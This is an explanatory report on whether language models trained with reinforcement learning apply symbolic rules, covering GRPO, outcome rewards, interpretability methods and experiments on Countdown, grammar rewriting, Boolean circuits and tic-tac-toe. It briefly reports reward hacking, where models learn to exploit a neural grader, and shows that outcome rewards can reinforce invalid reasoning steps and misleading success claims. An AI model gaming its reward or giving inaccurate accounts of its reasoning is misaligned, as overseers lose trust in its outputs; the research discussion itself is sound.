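# Do reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning check symbolic rules? Positions and evidence

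## Rewards, written reasoning and what "rule-checking" could mean

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Companies train many of these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. On tasks with strict rules, such as arithmetic, logic puzzles and board games, the chain of thought often reads as if someone were checking each step against the rules. Researchers disagree about whether the models apply those rules or have learned procedures that take less computation and whose output mostly agrees with the rules.

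A small puzzle is enough to show the difficulty. The task is to make 28 from the numbers 20, 14 and 40, using each number once, with the four basic operations of arithmetic. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model of three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on puzzles of this type, which go by the name Countdown. For this one the model wrote out five attempts and put a tag after each:

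| Attempt | Value the model wrote | True value | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | 6 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | 28 | this works |

The last attempt solves the puzzle. In the first attempt, the model got the subtraction wrong but still attached the correct tag, since neither 6 nor −10 is 28. Someone who looked only at the tags would count all five checks as sound.

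### How the training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the historical example of this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models might have drawn on it in some way. DeepSeek started with a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text from web pages and e-books, and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program scored them, and training made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. After 10,400 rounds, the version trained with reinforcement learning alone (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) solved 77.9% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, on a single try, up from 15.6%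 at the start.

The score had two parts of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for code, whether the program passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not score the content of the reasoning. It also avoided using neural networks to grade these tasks, because it had found that a model learns to exploit such a grader's weaknesses during large-scale training, a problem known as reward hacking. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka calls scores from a fixed program "verifiable rewards", the common term, and gives the calculator and the compiler as typical graders.

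To turn scores into updates, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

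A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the puzzle and one is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If two of the four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the comparison has nothing to teach. (The standard deviation is then zero, so the version of the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant that keeps the division stable.)

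Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among the method's biases. Each right answer has an advantage of +1 when eight of 16 answers are right, but +3.87 when only one is. A lucky guess on a hard problem therefore pushes the model strongly towards whatever text surrounded it.

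The training objective multiplies each advantage by the text's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. It also limits what the update can gain by moving this ratio far from 1, so that a single batch cannot change the model drastically.

When the reward concerns only the final answer, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response the same advantage. If the five-line trace above appeared in a GRPO group, the false line about −10 would get the same upward push as the line that solves the puzzle. Over many samples, training will discourage habits that tend to spoil the answer, but a false line that never affects the answer might survive indefinitely. Lee and colleagues probably used a different update. They followed the R1-Zero recipe, but their settings include a learning rate for a critic, which GRPO does not have.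 A critic can spread credit less evenly over the text, though the reward still covers only the final answer and the format.

GRPO's usual objective also penalizes the current model for drifting from a frozen reference copy. The penalty is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities, multiplied by a coefficient. For a single token the estimate is q − ln q − 1, where q is the reference copy's probability for that token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.19 when the current model has doubled the token's probability, and about 0.31 when it has halved it.

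If the reference copy stays fixed at the base model (the model as it stood before this training), a large penalty for departing from it favours procedures that the base model already tends to produce. In practice this constraint is often weak. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so for most of the run the model was compared with a recent version of itself. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies models that call tools while doing mathematics, omits the penalty. We can therefore infer little from the mere presence of a penalty about whether training can take a model beyond the procedures it already tended to produce.

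Everything so far concerns an outcome reward, which is a score for the final answer. A process reward scores the individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried this too. A judge scores each step, the scores are put on a common scale across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose the false first line in our trace has a scaled score of −2 and each of the other four lines has +0.5. The tokens of the false line then get an advantage of 0 and those of the second line get +2, so training no longer reinforces the false line along with the rest of the successful trace.

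Process rewards are hard to implement because they require a way to grade the reasoning steps. *DeepSeekMath* used a neural network to do this, an approach DeepSeek later avoided for fear of reward hacking. A program could easily check the arithmetic in a Countdown trace, but no such program exists for most reasoning in ordinary language.

Many arguments about training depend on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. DeepSeek-R1, the company's finished model, had a pass@1 of 79.8% on AIME 2024 and a pass@64 of 90.0%. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it will solve the problem at least once in 64 attempts about 47% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts almost always.

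Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers use large values of k to test whether a base model could already solve the problems that the trained model solves on its first attempt. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, survey the resulting dispute about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. But pass@k counts correct final answers regardless of how the model reached them, so random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%.

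### Where a rule can sit

*DeepSeek-R1* calls its rewards "rule-based", and Raschka mentions "symbolic verifiers". Both phrases describe the grader, but readers can easily take them to describe the model too. The rule that each number may appear only once could be applied by the grader, in the written steps, in the model's internal computation, or by an external program that the model calls.

The grader implements the rule in a few lines of ordinary code. The Countdown grader in the Swift toolkit compares the sorted numbers in the model's final equation with the sorted numbers from the puzzle and gives zero if the two lists differ. A grader from PyTorch, the machine-learning library, gives one reward for a correct expression, a separate format reward for any other answer, and nothing if there is no answer. It checks whether a chain of thought exists, but its correctness test does not use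 the chain's contents. Lee and colleagues used the TinyZero codebase. Its grader, which Oumi (2025) distributes in slightly modified form, also starts by extracting the equation from the model's text. These graders do not distinguish a trace with a false first line from a trace without one.

The written steps could follow the rule whether or not the grader looks at them, so someone has to check them to find out. The puzzle above can be checked by hand in a minute, and four of its five lines are correct. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial setting in which a program can check every line. Their model rewrites strings of symbols under a known grammar. It is rewarded for reaching the right final symbol and for its steps, which only need to have the required layout. A step can therefore break the grammar and still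 lead to a full reward, and the researchers can see exactly when that happens.

The model's internal computation is the arithmetic inside the network that produces each next token. Valid written steps do not establish how that computation reaches the answer. A network might reproduce the form of a valid derivation by imitating thousands of similar ones, or it might work out the answer in a way that does not appear in the text.

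Rule-checking by an external program is the easiest case to overlook. *DeepSeekMath* reports that one of its models, before reinforcement learning, scored 46.8% on a set of competition problems when it reasoned in text alone and 57.4% when it could also write and run programs. In *Using, Learning, and Removing Tools*, a Stanford student project, Sierra and Xie gave a Countdown model a calculator because such models often find a plausible plan but then make arithmetic mistakes. If a calculator returns 6 for 40 − 14 − 20, the calculator has applied the rules of subtraction, and the model only has to send it the right expression and copy the result.

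A rule-based reward establishes that rules are checked in the first of these locations, the grader, but establishes nothing about the other three. Because the grader returns only a number, the update does not distinguish between two procedures that earn the same numbers on the training puzzles, even if one applies the rule and the other has never represented it.

One reasonable reply is that if the puzzles are varied enough, every shortcut might fail somewhere, and the rule would be the easiest procedure to learn that scores well everywhere. This may be true for some tasks, but it depends on the puzzles and on what networks learn easily, so it needs its own evidence.

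### What would count as checking a rule

In this report, explicit rule-checking requires three things. The model's internal activity must represent the rule. The check must work the same way whatever items fill the rule's roles, so that it treats 14 and 37 alike when they occupy the same place. And the result of the check must cause the model's next step, such as writing "not 28" or ending the search.

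Several cheaper procedures would produce the same tag on the last line of our trace:

| Procedure | Why it leads to "this works" | A change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | This puzzle and its solution occurred in training | Ask for 42 from 30, 21 and 60, which has the same structure |
| Heuristic | After several failed sums, a division that comes out whole usually ends the search | Keep the attempt and change the target to 27 |
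| Simple matching | The last number in the line is the same as the target in the prompt | Offer 14 + 14 = 28, which uses 14 twice and leaves out 20 and 40 |
| Explicit rule-checking | The expression uses each number once and its value equals the target | None of these changes should mislead it |

New puzzles tend to reveal lookup and heuristics, but simple matching is harder to rule out. It can determine the tag, and it works for any target, so it does not depend on particular numbers. It could fairly be called a rule ("accept a line that ends in the target"), but it is not the puzzle's rule, because it ignores how the model reached the number and which numbers it used. Simple matching would also explain the first line of the trace, where the tag was right although the calculation was wrong. The circuit that Lee and colleagues found in their model includes components that attend to the target.

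The three requirements don't always come together. One of them is that an operation work for any items. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied it with sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow either an ABA pattern (dog, cat, dog) or an ABB pattern (dog, cat, cat). The model sees complete examples and has to finish a new one with different words. Knowing about dogs and cats doesn't help, because the answer depends only on a token's role, meaning whether it matches the first or the second item.

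Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a similar task, without reinforcement learning. In some runs, they rigged the data so that each token appeared only in role A or only in role B. The networks could then succeed by memorising each token's role, and they still scored close to the maximum on new sequences of the same kind. Li and Webb then replaced the internal representation of role A with that of role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer changed to the one the opposite pattern would give. This "flip rate" was 98% for networks trained on unrigged data and close to zero for those trained on fully rigged data, a difference that did not show in the test scores.

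### Instruments for looking inside

If scores and written steps cannot show whether a model checks rules, researchers have to examine the network itself, which requires access to its internals. Most of this work therefore uses small models that anyone can download. These typically have three billion parameters, as the Countdown model does, and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The analysis starts from activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. In the Countdown trace, the relevant ones are those computed just before the model writes "this" or "not". They contain all the information the network can use at that point to choose the next token, but they are unlabeled, so they have to be interpreted.

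An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Researchers can see how strongly a head draws on each earlier position, such as the 28 in the prompt. This shows where information could have come from, but not what the head passes on or whether later parts of the network use it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether an attempt has reached the target. With the controls that make probes trustworthy, a successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) studied models trained by GRPO to play tic-tac-toe. They showed the models boards that could never arise in a legal game. Probes separated these from legal boards perfectly at every layer,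 but the models still proposed ordinary moves, as they did on legal boards.

Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a component through ablation, which means removing the component, or setting its output to zero, and seeing which behaviour disappears. Lee and colleagues stopped their model from recognising correct solutions by switching off as few as three attention heads. A result like this shows that the behaviour depends on the component under those conditions, but not that the component produces the behaviour alone. The removal may also have broken something more general, so careful studies remove random components for comparison.

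In activation patching, researchers replace activations in one run with those from another and see whether the output changes accordingly. Yang and colleagues used pairs of contexts such as "dog, cat, dog" and "cat, dog, dog". Both end in the same word, but that word plays role A in the first and role B in the second. If patching the activations at that last word makes the model finish the next example by the other pattern, the activations carry the word's role and the model uses it. This conclusion depends on how well the two contexts are matched, because patching also transfers any other difference between them.

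Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour shifts. Lee and colleagues steered with directions taken from their probe and could make the model output a claim of success when it had not found a solution. Such a direction can therefore control the verdict, but this does not prove that the model reaches its verdicts that way without steering. The effect also depends on the steering strength. Hu and colleagues report work in which steering too strongly made a model revert to its original behaviour.

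Finally, a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, which people then try to interpret. It can reveal structure that nobody thought to probe for, but the feature names are human interpretations, and the features depend partly on the text used to train the autoencoder. Nagar and Tan trained theirs on general text because earlier work had found that training on a narrow collection of text produces tidy features that reflect the collection more than the model.

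### Three views

Researchers using these methods disagree somewhat about how far to trust them, and they have reached three main views of how reinforcement learning affects the way a model handles rules.

Abdulsalam and colleagues defend the first view, that reinforcement learning combines elementary steps the base model can already perform into new, valid operations that the model can reuse.

Nagar and Tan represent the second view, which is that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to make better use of cues already visible in the prompt, while the model's grasp of deeper structure remains weak.

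On the third reading, symbol-like mechanisms arise when a network learns from large amounts of text, before any reinforcement learning. This reading rests largely on Yang and colleagues' findings, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats as evidence of learned symbol manipulation.

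## The view that reinforcement learning builds valid rule operations

The main evidence for this view comes from a string-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, in which a program can check every line the model writes.

### A grammar with auditable steps

The grammar has 20 symbols, and each symbol has between one and three strings that can replace it. No two symbols share a string, so each string can turn back into only one symbol. Replacing a symbol with one of its strings is an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction. For example, if b can expand to dff, c to ae, and a to bc, then the word dffae contracts to a in three steps: dffae → bae → bc → a.

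The researchers first trained a small network from scratch (about 38 million parameters, estimated from its dimensions) on random chains of 5 to 50 steps. Each step applied one rule to the result of the previous step. The chains mixed expansions with contractions and had no goal, so the network learned what a legal step looks like but saw no worked solutions.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a program created each problem by expanding a target symbol several times. The model had to contract the resulting word back to the target within 256 tokens. The shortest solution that applies one rule at a time fits this limit at Difficulty 1, but is one step too long at Difficulty 2 and two steps too long at Difficulty 3. Training problems went up to Difficulty 3 and test problems up to Difficulty 5.

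The reward was 1 or 0 and depended only on the final symbol and on whether each step started from the word that the previous step produced. In the three-rule example, the trace dffae → be → a would therefore earn a reward of 1, although no rule permits either of its steps.

After training, the researchers ran a separate program over the traces and sorted the contractions into four kinds:

| Kind of step | Example | Status under the grammar |
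|---|---|---|
| Primitive | dff → b | A single rule |
| Macro | bae → a | Two rules in sequence: ae → c, then bc → a |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | Two independent rules at once: dff → b and ae → c |
| Spurious | dffa → b | No combination of rules gives this result |

Abdulsalam and colleagues write in the main text that the model receives only the word, but in their appendices they write that it also receives the target symbol. If the target is hidden, an invalid step will usually lead to the wrong symbol, so the reward indirectly penalises invalid steps. If the target is visible, the model could write a single step from the prompt straight to the target and receive the full reward every time. Valid steps would then be more surprising, though perhaps not by much, because the base model had been trained only on valid steps and might never have tried this shortcut.

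### From single rules to macros

To find out what the base model could already do, the researchers gave it 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, 16 at each of five difficulty levels. It solved 62.5% of the problems at Difficulty 1, 18.75% at Difficulty 2 and 6.25% (one problem) at Difficulty 3. It solved none at Difficulties 4 and 5, despite 16,384 attempts at each level. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both of these levels within 16 attempts.

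Sixteen problems per level is a small sample, and no finite number of attempts can prove that success was impossible. The base model's few successes at Difficulties 2 and 3 also suggest that it already wrote an occasional shortcut, valid or not, since the single-rule route doesn't fit. Still, the model needed more than a thousand attempts before training and at most 16 afterwards, and that difference matters in practice.

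In the audit, successful traces from early in training consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macros started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive contractions by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions appeared later and grew steadily. The model found new macro rules fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it wrote had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had settled on a set of macros rather than finding a new shortcut for each problem.

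For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the base model by rejection fine-tuning. This method also samples several attempts per problem, but it discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes word for word. Both runs used the same problems, reward and number of attempts. The model trained by rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and the GRPO model overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems.

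The model trained with rejection fine-tuning also wrote many steps that were not single rules, so its failure was not due to a lack of exploration. But most of those steps were spurious. GRPO produced more macros and parallel contractions, and few spurious steps.

### Why GRPO can suppress invalid steps

Neither method checks steps against the grammar, so the difference needs an explanation. Abdulsalam and colleagues derive one from the GRPO advantage formula. Take a group of G attempts at one problem, of which n succeed. The rewards are 1 for the successes and 0 for the failures, so the mean is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G. Putting these into the formula gives

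advantage of a success = √((G − n)/n)

advantage of a failure = −√(n/(G − n))

Now pick any feature that a trace either has or lacks, such as a particular spurious contraction. Say that it occurs in s of the successes and f of the failures. If we ignore the clipping, the KL penalty and differences in length, the total push on that feature is the sum of the advantages of all the traces that contain it:

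s·√((G − n)/n) − f·√(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) · (s/n − f/(G − n))

The square root on the right is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures. The sign therefore depends only on the bracket, which is the feature's share among the successes minus its share among the failures. GRPO encourages steps that are more common in successful attempts and discourages steps that are more common in failed ones.

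Suppose the model makes eight attempts and four succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. A valid macro occurs in three successes and one failure. A spurious step occurs in two successes and three failures.

| Step | Share of successes | Share of failures | Push from GRPO | What rejection fine-tuning copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid macro | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = +2 | Three traces that contain it |
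| Spurious step | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 × (0.50 − 0.75) = −1 | Two traces that contain it |

Rejection fine-tuning never uses the three failed traces that contain the spurious step. It trains the model to imitate four other traces, two of which also contain that step.

The actual experiments used groups of four, where the contrast between GRPO and rejection fine-tuning can be starker. If one attempt succeeds and all four contain the same spurious step, GRPO's upward and downward pushes on that step cancel. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole successful trace, including the spurious step.

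Rejection fine-tuning does not necessarily make spurious steps more common. In the example with eight attempts, five (62.5%) contained the spurious step. A model that reproduced the accepted traces perfectly would write it slightly less often, 50% of the time. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning pushes in the same direction as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward. They attribute the gap to the model repeatedly imitating small batches, including any useless steps in them.

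The comparison with rejection fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of using failures. GRPO also gives each success more weight when successes are rare, while rejection fine-tuning weights all accepted traces equally. This difference in weighting could account for some of GRPO's lead on the hardest problems.

The derivation also gives this view only limited support, because the formula has no term for validity. GRPO favours whatever correlates with success, including invalid steps that help.

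In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove a more general version of this for a simplified model that picks one of several fixed operations at each step. Training on final answers makes an operation more likely at a given step exactly when choosing it raises the chance of a correct final answer. Whether the correct operation raises that chance depends partly on how good the model is at the other steps.

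In their small example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the model writes two digits. Writing 1 twice is always right, writing 2 twice is right only when the prompt is 1, and writing one of each is always wrong. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. Choosing 1 at one step then succeeds with probability p, since the other digit must also be 1, and choosing 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Choosing 1 is more likely to succeed only if p is above 1/3. A model that starts below that threshold learns to write 2 twice and stays at 50% accuracy, although it could have written 1 twice from the beginning.

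In a maze experiment, GRPO made valid traces less common for one model. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to write out the steps of A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, and then a route through the maze. For a model trained on cave-like mazes, GRPO raised the share of correct routes on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A second model, trained on mazes without loops, improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on its own kind of maze, and its traces stayed about 97% to 98% valid.

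The difference probably comes from how each task connects the steps to the answer. In the rewrite grammar, each step works on the result of the one before, and the last step produces the answer, so a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In the maze task, the model writes the route separately after the trace, and it can write a good route even when the trace is faulty. If this is right, outcome rewards select for valid steps only where invalid steps usually lead to wrong answers, and we should not expect the result from the grammar to hold for every kind of written reasoning.

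### What the base model has to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining to see what reinforcement learning needed from it. They multiplied the weight of contractions by a factor ρ whenever the chain generator chose its next step. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the contraction has a probability of 1/4 when ρ is 1 and 4/7 when ρ is 4, the value in their main experiments. A high ρ puts more contractions in the pretraining data overall, and more of them in a row.

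With a low ρ, the later reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions. With higher values, they appeared earlier and in greater numbers. The researchers also trained a control model with the same overall share of contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer runs of consecutive contractions. It behaved much more like the model trained at ρ = 1 than the one trained at ρ = 2, which suggests that the amount of practice with contractions does not explain the difference.

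So the base model needed both to know the rules and to have seen them applied one after another towards a shorter word. Reinforcement learning then compressed these sequences into single steps, or macros. This partly supports the view that the important learning happens in pretraining, although the pretraining text contained no macros. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the base model as supplying ingredients that reinforcement learning builds into procedures. The control supports this description, at least for such a small network on such a narrow task.

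### From fixed strings to variables

The grammar is limited as evidence for symbolic operations because a model could memorise a few hundred macros and look exactly like one that had learned to combine rules. The grammar's symbols are arbitrary and never change their meaning, so the macro bae → a is always the same string. Abdulsalam and colleagues admit this limitation and address it with a second experiment on Qwen3-4B, an open model of four billion parameters that had already had ordinary pretraining.

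The task was to simplify Boolean circuits, which are chains of logic gates that take true or false as inputs. A single step removes one gate. For example, the circuit A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) has two gates, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true". Since B ⊕ B is always false, a step-by-step solution replaces it with 0 and then simplifies A ⊕ 0 to A. A macro goes directly from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A.

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so no macro appeared twice as the same string. The gates had meaningless labels instead of names such as XOR. Before reinforcement learning, supervised training taught the model what the labels meant and how to remove single gates, but included none of the macros that the researchers later analysed. GRPO then rewarded only the final answer, and the model had a budget of 128 tokens.

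The starting model solved 39 of the 40 test circuits that fit within the budget, but it rarely solved the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts at the four levels of longer circuits, each of which had 40. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro, and an exact check of each step found no solution that depended on an invalid macro.

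The researchers then grouped the macros by their form, with X and Y standing for any subexpression:

| Macro | Why it is valid | Required during GRPO | Correct uses where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Y ⊕ Y is always false | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y ⊕ not Y) → X | Y ⊕ not Y is always true | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Y ⊕ Y is always false | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | If X is false, both parts are false | No | 0 of 11 |

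The first two rows are the best evidence for this view. The 42 correct uses all involved different variables, which rules out a memorised list of strings. In the third row, the model extended what it had learned to a form that training never required. It failed completely in the fourth. The first three macros all involve finding a part that always has the same value and dropping it, while the fourth needs a different method. The model learned something more general than a string but much less general than Boolean algebra.

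It is harder to say whether GRPO created these operations. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data almost certainly included the identities of Boolean logic. The meaningless labels hid them at first, but the supervised stage taught the model what each gate does, which might have been enough to link the labels to those identities. However, the model used no undemonstrated macro before GRPO. The experiment can show that the operation became available through reinforcement learning, but the small network trained from scratch is better evidence about where such operations come from.

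### Composing functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached a similar conclusion with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. One removes adjacent repeated letters and another doubles every letter. The result depends on the order in which a model applies them, so the string aab becomes aabb if the removal comes first and ab if the doubling comes first.

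The model first learned each function separately. The researchers showed it the definitions while they collected correct solutions, then deleted the definitions from the training prompts so that it had to remember what each name did. In the second stage it saw only the names. The researchers split the functions into two sets, trained the model on combinations from one set and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had therefore learned every test function in the first stage but had never practised combining them.

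After reinforcement learning on single functions, a model reached about 90% accuracy on single functions but stayed below 25% on two nested functions and close to zero on three or more. When training included two nested functions, accuracy rose from about 5% to around 30% on three and from 1% to 15% on four, though the model had never trained on more than two. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems reached only 15% accuracy on two nested functions and never exceeded 2.6% on three.

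Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the errors on three-function problems. Before this training, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting. Afterwards none did, and 55% got the structure right but made a mistake inside one of the functions. This suggests that the model had learned how functions fit together, separately from what each one does.

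The skill carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of three-number puzzles before reinforcement learning on string combinations and 35% afterward. A model with the same string training that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

Other researchers have found that this kind of learning depends on certain conditions, the first being that the training rewards combinations of operations. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models of four to eight billion parameters on operations such as inserting items into a list or a search tree. Training on single operations did not reliably help with sequences of them, while training on sequences also helped with single operations.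 In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems, where the second needs the answer to the first, raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

The model must also occasionally reach a complete solution by chance, because with GRPO it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string and to add 3 to its first digit. All three could do both almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that combined them in 64 attempts. After GRPO, two of the three remained at zero. The third rose to 48% because, according to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before GRPO began.

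Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, report a result that they say is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Their task was arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled labels in place of the digits. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when supervised training had included some two-part problems, but it brought no improvement when supervised training had included only single problems. Qu's result may reconcile the two studies. The model used by Yuan and colleagues already solved about 5% of three-function problems before reinforcement learning, so it had successes to build on, while the model used by Krishnamurthy and colleagues may have had none.

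In Qu's experiments, some models learned digit addition only from examples that combined it with rotation. Before GRPO, they used it correctly in a few complete solutions but scored close to zero when asked to perform it alone. The bare question may have been unfamiliar to them. Still, a model can evidently use a step within a solution without having it as a separate skill that it can use anywhere, which is a reason to be careful about calling such a step an "operation".

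### Valid operations without visible checks

Even if we accept all of these results, they only partly meet the requirements for explicit rule-checking. The evidence is strongest for generality. The circuit macros worked for new variables every time in the two forms that training required, and the string model combined functions that it had never practised combining. There is no evidence about internal representation, because these researchers examined what the models wrote and not their activations. A valid trace also does not necessarily produce the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on outcomes does not in general make the written reasoning matter more to the answer.

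The remaining requirement is that the result of a check decide the next step. The grammar model's traces could hardly have shown a check even if there was one, because the model writes one rewrite after another in a format with no place for proposing a step, testing it and rejecting it. The Countdown model writes "not 28" after a failed attempt, which at least looks like a verdict. The only check against the grammar was the researchers' audit, and the model never received the result. A model that has learned good contractions might follow the grammar without checking anything, just as someone can write 7 × 8 = 56 from memory without checking the multiplication.

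Macros make this problem worse because they remove the steps in which a check could appear. When the model contracts bae directly to a, it does not write the intermediate word bc. The network might work out bc internally and apply the second rule to it, or it might associate bae directly with a. Either process would produce the same trace and explain why the model keeps reusing the same macros.

The model could succeed in the circuit experiment with a template, but not with a stored list of strings. The template would let it recognise and drop any expression combined with itself by ⊕, whatever the variables are called. This is a symbolic operation because it depends on the items' roles, not their names. But it is not a check, because it produces a step without comparing that step with the definition of the gates.

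The model's failure to simplify (X and Y) or X in any of 11 opportunities is some evidence for templates. A model that tested candidate simplifications against what the gates mean could have found this one too, since it follows from the same definitions as the other three. Training never required this macro, so the model may have had no incentive to find it, but it had no more incentive to simplify X or (Y ⊕ Y), which it did correctly in seven of nine cases.

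## The view that reinforcement learning teaches cues and heuristics

The circuit model's templates are much more limited than Boolean algebra. On the second view, most of what reinforcement learning teaches resembles these templates or is simpler. Nagar and Tan make the most direct case for this view because they tracked activations during training on a game small enough to analyse completely.

### Learning tic-tac-toe

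Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose a move in any of the 5,478 tic-tac-toe positions that legal play can reach. The reward for the main task had three equal parts, for making a legal move, using the required format and choosing the best move. A separate program had found the best moves by playing out every continuation, assuming neither side makes a mistake. To earn the full reward every time, a model has to choose the same moves as the program, but it doesn't have to search through continuations itself.

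Rotating or reflecting a board does not change the game, so most positions belong to a group of eight equivalent ones. When the researchers divided the positions at random, every test position had an equivalent in the training data. They therefore repeated the experiment with a second division that kept each group either entirely in training or entirely out of it.

Going by scores alone, the largest model learned to play fairly well. It chose the best move 8.0% of the time before training and 75.6% afterwards. With the second division of the data, it scored 72.9% on positions from its training data and 71.9% on positions from unseen groups, so it had not simply memorised the answers. It also drew all 16 complete games against a lightweight commercial model.

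### What changed inside the model

Nagar and Tan tested seven hypotheses about what the model represents. For most of them, they trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt and scored each probe by its AUC. For a yes-or-no property, the AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random position with the property above a random position without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The results below come from a middle layer of the largest model.

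| Property | Meaning | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Whose move it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Game stage | Early, middle or late, by number of moves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Legality | Whether legal play can reach the position | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Line pattern | How the pieces fill a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Strategic situation | For example, a guaranteed win or a threat to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |
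| Symmetry | Whether two positions are rotations or reflections of each other | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The symmetry score comes from a different test, which measures whether equivalent positions have more similar activations than unrelated positions from the same stage of the game. The seventh hypothesis was that the activations would separate positions where the model picks the best move from those where it doesn't, but they showed no clear separation.

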